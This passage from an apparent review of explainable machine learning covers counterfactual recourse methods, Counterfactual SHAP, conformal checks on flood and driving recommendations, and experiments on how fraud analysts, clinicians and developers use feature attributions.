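For a linear model, a standard solver either finds the easiest change or proves that none exists. This took less than a tenth of a second in experiments by Ustun and colleagues. An ordinary search can miss a change that would work, so finding nothing doesn't prove that a person's prediction is fixed. After finding the easiest change, the program rules out that combination of features and searches again, producing a list of options that Ustun and colleagues call a flipset. In their made-up example, a refused applicant could go from five credit cards to three, or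 cut their debt from $3,250 to $1,000. Responsiveness scores use similar constraints but count all the single-feature changes that work.

If the 580-point applicant cannot wait for a longer credit history, cutting card use and earning more are tied at a distance of 1. So is every mixture of the two, such as 5 points less card use and 10,000 dollars more income. The formula gives no reason to prefer any of them. DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), a program from Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, deals with this by suggesting several changes at once. As *Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) sets it out, DiCE minimises

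average miss + λ₁ × average distance from the person − λ₂ × diversity

The diversity of two suggestions a distance D apart is 1 − 1/(1 + D)². Cutting card use to 30 per cent and cutting it to 29 per cent are 0.1 apart, which gives a diversity of 0.17. Cutting card use and earning 20,000 dollars more are 2 apart, which gives 0.89, so DiCE would favour that pair.

The suggestions do not always change the model's decision. When Mothilal and colleagues ran DiCE with its default settings, at least 96 per cent of its suggestions did so on three datasets, but on hospital admissions the share ranged from 68 to 99 per cent. A lender can easily catch such failures by running the model on each suggestion before sending it.

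These methods all change features as if each could move separately, whereas causal recourse accounts for an action's effects on other features. Suppose the 580-point applicant would use part of a 15,000-dollar raise to cut card use by 2.5 percentage points. The raise would then add 15 points directly and 5 through lower card use, which is enough. A plain counterfactual would ignore the change in card use and recommend a 20,000-dollar raise. But causal recourse requires a correct causal model, and unlike improvement-focused recourse, it may still recommend gaming.

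### SHAP with approved neighbours as background

In *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, Albini, Long and colleagues (2021) keep SHAP's formula but choose the background data separately for each person. Their method, Counterfactual SHAP, compares a refused applicant with similar people whom the model approved, by default the 100 nearest in the training data. It also gives each feature a direction, "up" if the approved neighbours' average value is higher than the applicant's and "down" if it is lower.

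Suppose the approved neighbours of the 580-point applicant average 4 years of credit history, 3 missed payments, 32 per cent card use and an income 4,000 dollars above the overall average. Their average score is 605 points.

| Feature | Ordinary SHAP | Counterfactual SHAP | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history | −50 | −5 | up |
| Missed payments | −30 | 0 | none |
| Card use | −10 | −16 | down |
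| Income | 0 | −4 | up |

Card use moves from third place to first, and income no longer scores zero. The scores now add up to −25, much closer to the 20 points the applicant is missing. But the applicant still can't tell from them how much to change. An applicant who matched the neighbours' card use of 32 per cent would reach only 596 points.

Albini and colleagues tested the method with XGBoost models on the HELOC data, LendingClub loans and wine ratings. They simulated users who changed only the top-ranked features, in the direction given, and measured how far each user had to move them to reverse the decision. The strongest competitor was ordinary SHAP with approved cases in general as the background. The table shows the percentage of users for whom Counterfactual SHAP led to a smaller change, minus the percentage for whom it led to a larger one.

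| Features the user could change | HELOC | LendingClub | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −7.8 | +7.9 |
| 3 | +6.3 | +5.0 | +15.2 |
| 5 | +6.4 | +17.1 | +9.7 |

The gains are modest, and for users who changed only the top feature, ordinary SHAP did better on both loan datasets. Some of the gain may also come from Counterfactual SHAP's directions, which were tailored to each person, rather than from its new background. The other methods had to use one direction per feature for everybody.

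The number of neighbours also matters. With only one neighbour and five changeable features, the HELOC result fell to −31.7. With 1,000 neighbours, the wine result fell to −37.0, probably because many of the neighbours were no longer similar to the case being explained.

The theorem that nobody can reliably read directions from SHAP scores doesn't directly cover this method. The method's background changes with the model, so the method as a whole is not linear in the sense the theorem requires.

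### One flood policy explained three ways

Fernandes Machado and Huang compared SHAP, LIME and counterfactual recommendations for one Florida policyholder. An XGBoost model predicted a loss ratio (damage as a share of insured value) of 0.40 for the policyholder's house, while the average prediction was 0.32. The house has a crawlspace below ground level, is not elevated, and has its contents on the lowest floor, all of which the owner could change.

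The owner could not control six of the ten entries in the SHAP list, including the age of the building and the cause of the damage, which nobody knows before a flood. The other four nearly cancelled out, adding up to about −0.002. LIME's list also had six entries the owner could not control, and it left out elevation. An owner could not have learned from either list how much the prediction could fall.

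The counterfactual search aimed for a 10 per cent reduction, to about 0.36. Four of its recommendations went further than that:

| Crawlspace | House | Contents | Predicted loss ratio | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | Elevate | Leave on lowest floor | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| Keep | Elevate | Leave on lowest floor | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Turn into finished basement | Leave as it is | Move some higher | 0.23 | 0.45 |
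| Turn into finished basement | Elevate | Leave on lowest floor | 0.17 | 0.38 |

Elevating the house would on its own lower the prediction by 0.13, ten times the SHAP score of 0.013 for elevation. The background data probably explain most of this difference. Only 14 per cent of the buildings in the training data are elevated, so SHAP mostly compares this house with others that aren't elevated either. If the score is about 14 per cent of the full effect, it should be around 0.018, close to the actual 0.013.

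The recommendations are much more useful than the lists, but some look doubtful. The model predicts more damage if the house is elevated and the crawlspace removed than if the house is only elevated. Its lowest prediction requires a finished basement in a house at risk of flooding, and it is hard to see why that would reduce the damage. For another house, the model predicted a smaller benefit from elevation than from moving the contents upstairs. Fernandes Machado and Huang suspect that the model was trained on too few elevated buildings. An insurer could use such recommendations to find faults in its model, but a homeowner might spend a lot of money following one.

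### Testing whether the benefit is likely

The upper limits in the table come from conformal prediction, a method that uses a model's past errors to put a range around new predictions. Fernandes Machado and Huang kept some claims out of training and measured the model's error on each. They divided each error by σ, an estimate of how unpredictable cases of that kind are, and found the value q that about 80 per cent of the results did not exceed. For a recommended case x′,

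upper limit = f(x′) + q × σ(x′)

A recommendation passes the test if its upper limit is no higher than the target. None of the four flood recommendations passed, although the last came close, with an upper limit of 0.38 against a target of about 0.36.

They also ran the test on synthetic data about driving habits. One driver had a predicted claim frequency of 22 per cent a year and wanted to get below 20 per cent. Avoiding extreme acceleration would lower the prediction to 18 per cent, but with an upper limit of 35 per cent. Avoiding both rush-hour driving and extreme braking would lower it to 10 per cent, with an upper limit of 20 per cent, which just passes.

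Four search programs produced recommendations for 1,000 drivers. The model predicted that all the recommendations from three of the programs would work, and 74 per cent of those from the fourth. Yet only 0.2 to 3.8 per cent of the recommendations passed the test at 80 per cent confidence. Those that passed required an average of 2.7 changes, compared with 1.4 for recommendations chosen without the test, but had larger predicted benefits.

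The test is based on a driver's actual claims, which depend partly on luck, so a change could lower the risk of everyone who made it and still fail the test. These figures therefore don't mean that at least 96 per cent of the advice was wrong.

Passing the test also guarantees only that at most 20 per cent of all profiles in the population both pass and miss the target. If half of all profiles pass, at least 60 per cent of those must meet the target, but if only a fifth pass, all of them could miss it. The guarantee also applies to people drawn at random, whereas a search deliberately picks cases with low predictions. Even a correct upper limit for people who already have certain habits doesn't prove that adopting those habits would make someone else safer.

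### Impossible people

A search can propose a case that could not exist. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, previous grade-point average and entrance-exam score. They then searched for the smallest change to each student's data that would produce an average prediction. With an ordinary squared distance, the search proposed grade-point averages of −1.6 and 8.4. Grade-point averages vary over a much narrower range than exam scores, so even an absurd change added little to the distance. After they divided each feature's change by its median absolute deviation (MAD), the search changed the exam scores and not the grade-point averages. The first searches also proposed fractional and negative values for race, until they allowed only the two values in the data.

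Good counterfactuals are harder to produce for images. Alterations that people can barely see can change a network's classification, and the altered image may lie slightly outside the range of real images. Wachter and colleagues conclude that counterfactuals are not yet reliable explanations for this kind of data.

A suggestion can also be bad advice even when every value in it is possible. One flipset that Ustun and colleagues produced for a 28-year-old borrower included raising the number of payments made 60 to 89 days late from zero to one, which their constraints allowed. A lender can prevent such advice by specifying which way each feature may change, but only if someone thinks of every case.

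### Wrong costs and side effects

Scaling features by how much they vary does not show how hard they are to change. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) describe two lenders with different training data. An extra year in a job counts as much as 5,000 dollars of income on one lender's scale and 10,000 on the other's, so the lenders could give the same person different advice.

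The tie in the 600-point example is just as fragile. If the MAD of income were 40,000 dollars instead of 20,000, the raise would have a distance of 0.5 and rank ahead of cutting card use. If the MAD were 10,000 dollars, the raise would have a distance of 2 and rank behind it. The applicant's ability to earn more or pay down the card would be the same in both cases.

Ustun and colleagues use percentiles, which show where a person ranks in the population, to measure how hard a change is. In one of their formulas, changes count as harder near the top. Moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile halves the share of people who rank higher, and counts as 6.6 times as hard as moving from the 50th to the 55th. By default, the formula treats all features as equally hard to change. An expert can adjust this, but as Barocas and colleagues point out, the same change is also harder for some people than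 for others. To estimate how hard it is for a particular applicant, a lender might need to know about their health, family and plans, and collecting that information would invade the applicant's privacy.

Barocas and colleagues also show how a real action can affect features left out of the advice. Suppose a lender counts both income and time in the current job, and tells an applicant to earn $5,000 more. If the applicant moves to a better-paid job, their time in the job drops to zero and the lender may refuse them again. If they wait for a raise, their time in the job increases too, so less than $5,000 might be enough. To avoid this, Ustun and colleagues suggest also listing the features that must stay the same, or recommending slightly larger changes than necessary.

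Advice that helps someone get a loan may also harm them in other ways. Someone who needs a new employer's health insurance would be unwise to stay in their job just to look more settled to a lender. Approval is also not always the right target. A borrower who would accept only a low interest rate gains nothing from learning how to qualify for a high-rate loan, and qualifying for a low rate may require quite different changes.

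### When the model changes before the person does

The smallest change that wins approval usually leaves little margin. If the 580-point applicant cuts card use to 30 per cent, they reach exactly 600 points. If the lender meanwhile raises the threshold to 605, it will refuse them again. Cutting card use to 27.5 per cent would have been enough to meet the new threshold.

Retraining can do more damage than a small shift in the threshold, as it did in the college-admissions simulation. But that simulation assumed many people had followed the same advice, so it does not show how often ordinary retraining makes advice fail.

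*Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) notes that DiCE and other classical methods are designed for fixed, trained models. A model that uses in-context learning bases each prediction on example cases supplied with the new case. Changing the examples can therefore change the decision without retraining the model.

According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues proposed that the law should treat a counterfactual explanation as a promise. A lender would have to approve an applicant who made the recommended change, even if the lender's model had changed since. This would protect the applicant from retraining, but the lender would bear the risk that people who followed the old advice would not repay.

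### What the lender can hide and what it gives away

When several changes would work, whoever chooses among them has some power over the applicant. Barocas and colleagues describe a lender that picks the target interest rate for its explanation. It could pick the rate that suits the borrower or the most profitable one, and its advice would be accurate either way.

A true counterfactual can also fail to reveal discrimination. In the law-school example, the final explanations told some Black students that their predicted grade would have been average if they had scored higher on the exam and been white. The explanations for white students never mentioned race, although the same network made all the predictions. Wachter and colleagues therefore warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

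Applicants can also misuse the advice. Fernandes Machado and Huang note that a policyholder who learns which answers lower a premium could report those answers without changing anything. For features such as card use, a lender can check the applicant's account with another company, but an insurer would find it harder to check where someone keeps their furniture.

Offering more options reduces the lender's power to choose, but it also reveals more of the model. Suppose the lender tells the 580-point applicant the smallest change to each feature that would be enough on its own: 4 more years of history, 10 points less card use, 20,000 dollars more income or 2 fewer missed payments. An applicant who knows that the model is linear and that they are 20 points short can then work out nearly the whole scoring rule. Dividing 20 by each of the first three changes gives the exact slopes. Missed payments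 must be whole numbers, so the applicant can tell only that each one lowers the score by at least 10 points but less than 20.

More complicated models would take many more explanations to copy, but applicants can pool theirs. Ustun and colleagues mention an effort in Germany to reconstruct the Schufa credit score by crowdsourcing. They suggest calculating the minimum number of explanations needed to copy a model, so that a company can judge the risk.

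### A list, a change or both

A ranked list of reasons is useful for checking a decision, because it can reveal an error in the applicant's file. Barocas and colleagues see ranked lists and named changes as serving different forms of respect. A person deserves to know what counted most against them, which calls for a list of reasons, and also needs to know which choices would lead to a better result, which calls for a named change.

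An applicant who may want to appeal as well as reapply needs to know both the main reasons for the refusal and the easiest change that would reverse it. Knowing only the change, they could believe the refusal was within their control when it was mostly due to things they could not change, while knowing only the reasons could leave them working on the wrong thing. If no change would work, the lender should say so and give the reasons.

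The change a method names may not be the only one that would work. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes necessary from sufficient reasons and finds that nearly all existing methods for individual cases give sufficient ones. If such a method tells the 580-point applicant that cutting card use would be enough, earning more might also be enough.

Professionals can also use both kinds of explanation to decide how far to trust a prediction. In *Actionable Model-Centric Explanations (Student Abstract)*, Morales, Gisolfi and colleagues (2022) compared LIME's rankings with the smallest changes that would reverse a model's predictions about breast tumours. LIME consistently ranked three measurements as important. For the 17 test cases that the model got wrong, the suggested correction was to increase one of the three by 5 to 10 per cent. There was no such consistent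 correction for the other two, though very small changes in them could reverse a prediction. A doctor can't choose a patient's measurements, but can repeat a test when a small error in it would change the diagnosis.

### Models that people can read

A lender can avoid much of this complexity by using a model that applicants can read. Applicants who can see the 600-point rule can work out their own combinations of changes. The 580-point applicant could wait one year for 5 points, cut card use by 5 percentage points for 10, and earn 5,000 dollars more for the last 5. Applicants don't need a search program to estimate which combination suits them, and they can see how a change of job or a new missed payment would affect their score.

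Ustun and colleagues emphasise that a readable model doesn't guarantee that anyone can change its decision. A rule that uses only age is easy to read but offers no recourse. A linear model that approves at least some people and uses only changeable features offers everyone a route to approval, but it may require a drastic change, such as raising an income from $50,000 to $1 million.

Using fewer features in a model can even remove people's options. Ustun and colleagues trained logistic regressions on data from 30,000 credit-card customers, with increasingly strong penalties that pushed more of the weights to zero. The error rate barely changed, but the models with strong penalties used fewer features that people could change, so fewer people had any recourse. For the median person who still had recourse, the minimum shift required rose from 20 to 39 percentiles. They traced the lack of recourse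 to a feature that recorded whether someone had ever defaulted on a loan. Replacing it with one for recent defaults would let people recover over time.

Training data can matter just as much. In another experiment, they left everyone under 35 out of the training data. Young adults refused by the resulting model typically had to move some feature by at least 66 percentiles, compared with 14 for a model trained on all ages. Both models were linear, so a lender could read every weight and still miss the difference unless it checked what refused applicants would have to do.

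Fernandes Machado and Huang chose to explain existing models because they think insurers are unlikely to replace accurate ones just to communicate with customers. How much accuracy an insurer or lender would lose by switching to a simpler model depends on the data. Logistic regression ranked borrowers in the HELOC data almost as well as the random forest and XGBoost, but neural networks did much better than logistic regression on the pneumonia data. A lender with data like HELOC could publish a scoring rule without losing much accuracy, although competitors could then copy it.

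## What people do with feature scores

A list of scores may leave out information a reader needs, but some readers can supply it themselves. A fraud analyst knows what thieves tend to buy, a doctor knows how a disease develops, and a developer can look at the training data. Researchers have tested whether this added information is enough, mostly by asking people to decide cases with and without scores.

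Such a test has to separate the effect of the scores from the effect of the prediction they explain. In an experiment by Lundberg and colleagues, five anaesthesiologists used records of past operations to judge which patients were at risk of low blood oxygen. They did better with a system that showed a predicted risk and SHAP scores than without it. But Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* that nobody saw the prediction without the scores. The prediction may therefore have produced the whole improvement.

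### Fraud analysts and suspicious purchases

Amarasinghe and colleagues included that comparison in their experiment, which used real purchases from a large online retailer. The retailer's model, a random forest, rates each purchase's risk of fraud from 0 to 1,000. The retailer automatically approves most purchases below 500 and refuses those above 617, and analysts review the ones in between. In the experiment, three professional analysts reviewed 500 purchases under each of seven conditions. They could approve a purchase, refuse it or pass it to a senior colleague.

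At first they saw only the details of the purchase, then also the predicted risk, and then also a list of the six features with the largest attributions. The list came from LIME, TreeSHAP (a fast version of SHAP for models built from trees) or TreeInterpreter (another attribution method for tree models). In the last two conditions, the lists contained random features or irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

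The main measure was the money the retailer would lose through wrong decisions. With the values that Amarasinghe and colleagues chose after talking to the analysts, it works out as

loss = (0.8 × value of legitimate purchases refused + 3 × value of frauds approved) / (4 × value of all legitimate purchases)

Approving a 100-dollar fraud costs 300 dollars, while refusing an honest customer's 100-dollar purchase costs 80 dollars, because the customer may pay another way but may also never come back.

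| What the analysts saw | Loss | Correct decisions | Frauds caught | Seconds per purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 79 |
| Details and predicted risk | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 51 |
| The same, with TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 67 |
| The same, with TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 66 |
| The same, with LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 58 |
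| The same, with random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 56 |
| The same, with irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 62 |

Seeing the predicted risk made the analysts faster and more accurate. Adding attributions slowed them down and improved nothing, and real attributions worked no better than random ones. With LIME, the analysts had the highest share of correct decisions but also the highest loss, because they refused fewer honest customers and let more fraud through. The difference in loss could be due to chance. About 15 per cent of the purchases were fraudulent, so each condition contained only about 75 frauds, and catching eight fewer lowers the share of fraud caught by 11 percentage points.

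The attributions made the analysts feel more confident. They said they were sure of their decision 24 per cent of the time with the predicted risk alone, 27 per cent with TreeSHAP and 36 per cent with LIME, but they passed about as many purchases to a senior colleague as before. They recognised the random and irrelevant lists as poor information, but this didn't affect their results either.

In interviews, the analysts said the lists had helped them find parts of the record to look at. They wanted more context, such as how the highlighted features related to their own past decisions. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the model relied on the same signs of fraud the analysts already looked for, so the lists would have little to add.

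The order of the conditions is a weakness. Of the lists, the analysts saw TreeSHAP's first and those with random and irrelevant features last. By then they had probably learned to ignore lists, which may explain why they were slower with TreeSHAP than with random features.

The same three analysts had taken part in an earlier experiment, *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), with quite different results. They decided 62 per cent of cases correctly from the purchase details alone, 51 per cent with the predicted risk added, and 57 to 60 per cent with attributions as well. None of the three attribution methods differed significantly from the predicted risk alone, so the experiment doesn't show that attributions recovered any of the accuracy lost when the prediction was added. The researchers had chosen the cases so that half were fraudulent, and analysts used to much less fraud may have approved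 too many.

### More confidence without more accuracy

Since SHAP scores depend on how the method fills in missing features, another version might have helped the analysts more. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested eight versions in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*. Their 37 participants, including five professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of cases about credit, income, health risks in pregnancy and card fraud. For each case, they saw a predicted risk and could look up the person's details. Most cases also came with a bar chart of the four largest SHAP scores and short reasons such as "Age value of 70 is high". Participants then decided whether the case was risky and reported their confidence.

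None of the versions made a reliable difference to accuracy. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues report effects as odds ratios, where the odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong and a ratio of 1 means no effect. The eight ratios ran from 0.76 to 1.19. These estimates are fairly rough. The standard error for the highest ratio implies a 95 per cent range of about 0.8 to 1.7. Within that range, someone who is right 80 per cent of the time without scores would be right 76 to 87 per cent of the time with them. The experiment rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

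Confidence rose more clearly, though only for some versions of SHAP. Conditional SHAP, which fills in missing feature values from similar people, multiplied the odds of reporting higher confidence by 1.58. For someone who would otherwise be highly confident in half of all cases, that raises the share to about 61 per cent. A version that used counterfactuals as background data multiplied the odds by 1.55. For the common version, which fills in missing values from all the background data, the ratio was only 1.11, well within the margin of error, although Oliveira e Silva and colleagues write that explanations "consistently increased decision confidence".

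Researchers see a risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. Their participants made more mistakes when the model's prediction was further off. But people can feel surer of a decision without following the model more often. In the retailer's experiment, greater confidence didn't reduce the number of cases that analysts passed on.

The researchers also checked whether the usual computer tests of explanations predict what people find clear. One test measures how strongly the scores concentrate on a few features, on the assumption that short explanations are easier to use. People were less confident when the scores were more concentrated, and none of the tests predicted greater clarity or confidence. A lender therefore couldn't rely on these tests alone to choose a version of SHAP for its customers.

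Employees of the fraud-detection company Feedzai worked on all three fraud studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate teams would be. However, a different experiment, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), had a similar result. Participants first answered on their own, then saw an AI's answer and finally saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose to 49.8 per cent after they saw the AI's answer and did not change significantly after the explanation. Judging by the published statistics, the experiment had only about 27 participants, and the analysis combined several kinds of explanation.

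Those participants may have relied on the AI too little. They knew it had been right about 76 per cent of the time, so they would probably have done better by accepting more of its answers. The more confident they were at the start, the less likely they were to accept an answer that contradicted their own. An explanation that made them more willing to follow the AI could have helped them, but that effect would be harmful with a worse model.

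### Accepting advice and trusting it

Explaining advice doesn't always make people more likely to follow it. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes an experiment where some participants saw an AI's suggested prescription along with the features that had mattered most. The explanation did not significantly increase how closely they followed the suggestion. The suggestion alone may already have persuaded everyone who was open to it, or participants may have got into the habit early of using or ignoring the explanation.

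Several participants said that some of the listed features made no physiological sense. A clinician's knowledge can help them spot a possible problem in a list of scores, but the scores don't show what is wrong. An odd feature might reflect a fault in the model or a real pattern that doctors haven't noticed. In the pneumonia data, asthma's apparent protective effect was a real pattern, but basing treatment on it would have been dangerous. The same paper mentions a psychiatric prescribing tool whose explanations did not protect users from deliberately bad recommendations.

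People can also follow advice more often even when they say they trust it less. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, clinicians used either an explained AI prediction or the Centor score, a standard rule for estimating the chance of a strep infection. They were more likely to agree with the AI than with the Centor score, yet those who saw feature contributions reported less trust in the AI's advice. The improvement in the title is relative to the Centor score, so it reflects the AI's predictions as well as any benefit from the explanations.

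*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which explanations made people rely more on an AI, whether or not it was right. Researchers cannot detect this problem from user ratings. The people who rated Vitale and colleagues' prompt explanations as useful may have been right, but confirming that would require comparing their work with and without the scores.

### Looking for faults in a model

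Developers can act on a score in more ways than a doctor or a loan applicant can, and some of attribution's best-known successes have been with developers. For example, LIME's inventors used it to show that an image classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them. Snow is a spurious signal, meaning that it goes with the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it.

The people in such demonstrations usually know what fault to look for. To find out what happens when they don't, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment with 200 people, reported in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how willing they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible spurious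 signals. Participants saw either the predictions alone or one of three kinds of explanation: heat maps from SmoothGrad, concept scores from TCAV, or the training images that had most influenced a prediction.

Only the concept scores helped people notice that a classifier relied on a spurious signal, and only when people had received the warning and the signal was visible. The experiment did not include LIME or SHAP, so its results are evidence about attribution in general more than about either method.

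Adebayo and colleagues also compared explanations by computer, using models deliberately trained to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. If a developer looks only at X-rays without the tag, no heat map can highlight it. The maps for those X-rays also looked too much like a sound model's maps to raise suspicion. When an X-ray did contain a tag, attributions sometimes highlighted it even though the model ignored it, which could lead a developer to try to fix a fault that didn't exist.

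A developer who already suspects the tag can test it directly. Adebayo and colleagues did this to confirm which of their models were faulty:

spurious score = images that switch to the tag's class when someone adds the tag / all images tested

They ran this test on images without the tag that the model had put in another class. A model counted as faulty if the score was above 0.85, and as sound if it was below 0.1 for every signal. The test doesn't require attributions, but somebody has to think of the tag first.

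*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective at revealing unknown signals after all. It compares explainers computationally, without human participants. A program may detect a consistent difference between two sets of heat maps that a person looking at a few of them would miss.

### How developers read SHAP rankings

Developers who work with tabular data often start from SHAP's overall feature ranking, which is based on averages. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) interviewed ten developers for *Summarize with Caution*, and all ten used rankings of this kind. They used the rankings to check whether the top features made sense, decide which ones to study further and explain their models to others. They knew the average could mislead. One called the ranking "somewhat arbitrary" but valued it as a check that the model relied on reasonable features.

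Ranking features by their average score hides those that matter a great deal to only a few people. Suppose one feature scores 50 for one applicant in a hundred and 0 for everyone else, while another scores 1 for everyone. The first averages 0.5, so it ranks below the second, although it may determine the outcome for the applicants it affects. Ranking features by the difference between their highest and lowest scores would put the first one on top.

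Okeson and colleagues showed seven developers the usual feature ranking and then four others, each summarising the same scores differently. The extra rankings made the developers less certain that they understood the model, because they saw how much its behaviour varied between cases. That was probably an improvement, since earlier research had found that even experienced developers misuse such tools and trust them too much. But the developers also worried about how long it would take to compare several rankings, and one in a hurry may prefer the ranking that looks simple.

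The ten developers rarely stopped investigating once they had the scores. Between them they described more than forty strategies, including plotting a feature's scores for every case to look for outliers, comparing the patterns with what they already knew, and asking an expert in the field about anything unclear. These steps can supply information that the scores omit, but someone who has been refused a loan can't take most of them.

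### Scores, text and counterfactuals

*Prescribing a dose of transparency* reports interviews with cardiovascular professionals who compared SHAP, counterfactual explanations and Anchors, which explains a prediction with an if-then rule. Eight wanted a combination. Most liked SHAP for a quick overview and wanted counterfactuals for cases where the prediction seemed uncertain. One suggested that SHAP should "pop up by default", with counterfactuals a click away.

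These preferences match what each method computes. But the clinicians were describing what they wanted, and an interview cannot show which explanation would lead to better treatment. A doctor also can't learn what a drug would do by changing a patient's blood pressure in the model.

How an explanation is presented may matter as much to its recipients as how the scores are calculated. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with Occlusion-1, which scores each feature by how much the output changes when that feature alone is removed. Members of the public stood in for patients, and medical students for practitioners. Participants rated both their comprehension and their trust higher for Occlusion-1. However, when the researchers took format into account, the only remaining advantage was for Occlusion-1 as text over SHAP as a chart, so participants were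 probably responding more to the text format than to the calculation.

A clear sentence can still give poor advice. "Your short credit history counted most against you" would be easy for the applicant with 580 points to understand, but "you would have been approved with card use of 30 per cent" would be more useful. To test this, researchers could give people one of the two sentences, ask what they would change and run the lender's model on their answers. The experiments on fraud, prescribing and throat infections measured how well professionals judged a case, which doesn't require knowing how to change the outcome.

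### Why practitioners still find scores useful

Many people who use these methods at work think they help. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 44.1 per cent of the 34 respondents said that explanations had helped significantly in a recent project, and another 32.4 per cent said they had helped moderately. But many had difficulty explaining results to end users, 38.2 per cent had trouble fitting explanations into their workflow, and 44.1 per cent did not know how to check an explanation's quality.

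Only 34 people responded, so each percentage has a wide margin of error. The 44.1 per cent who reported significant help were 15 people. Of all respondents, 70.6 per cent worked in academia. People who had found explanations useful may also have been more willing to answer, as Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge. The question about helpfulness covered every kind of explanation. Feature attribution was the most common, but some respondents also used counterfactuals, concepts or other methods.

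Respondents' goals help reconcile their answers with the experiments. The most common goals were to understand patterns in data and to increase trust, each at 58.8 per cent, followed by finding faults and improving models at 52.9 per cent. A surprising score can be useful to a researcher exploring data even if it only suggests what to investigate next. A fraud analyst, however, has to decide on each purchase in about a minute or less.

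To judge whether explanations were correct, 44.1 per cent of respondents compared them with expert knowledge, 38.2 per cent ran checks suited to their field, and only 11.8 per cent conducted a user study. Comparing scores with expert knowledge can expose an absurd feature, but not a mistake that looks plausible, like the advertising effect in the subscription example.

Three specialists who tried XALIGN, the software that displays scores beside rules, could also check what they saw against their own knowledge. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues report that the specialists found the display useful for identifying influential features and for not trusting a prediction too much. The one specialist without a background in explanation methods found it harder to connect the rules with the scores. But three opinions are weak evidence that the display leads to better decisions.
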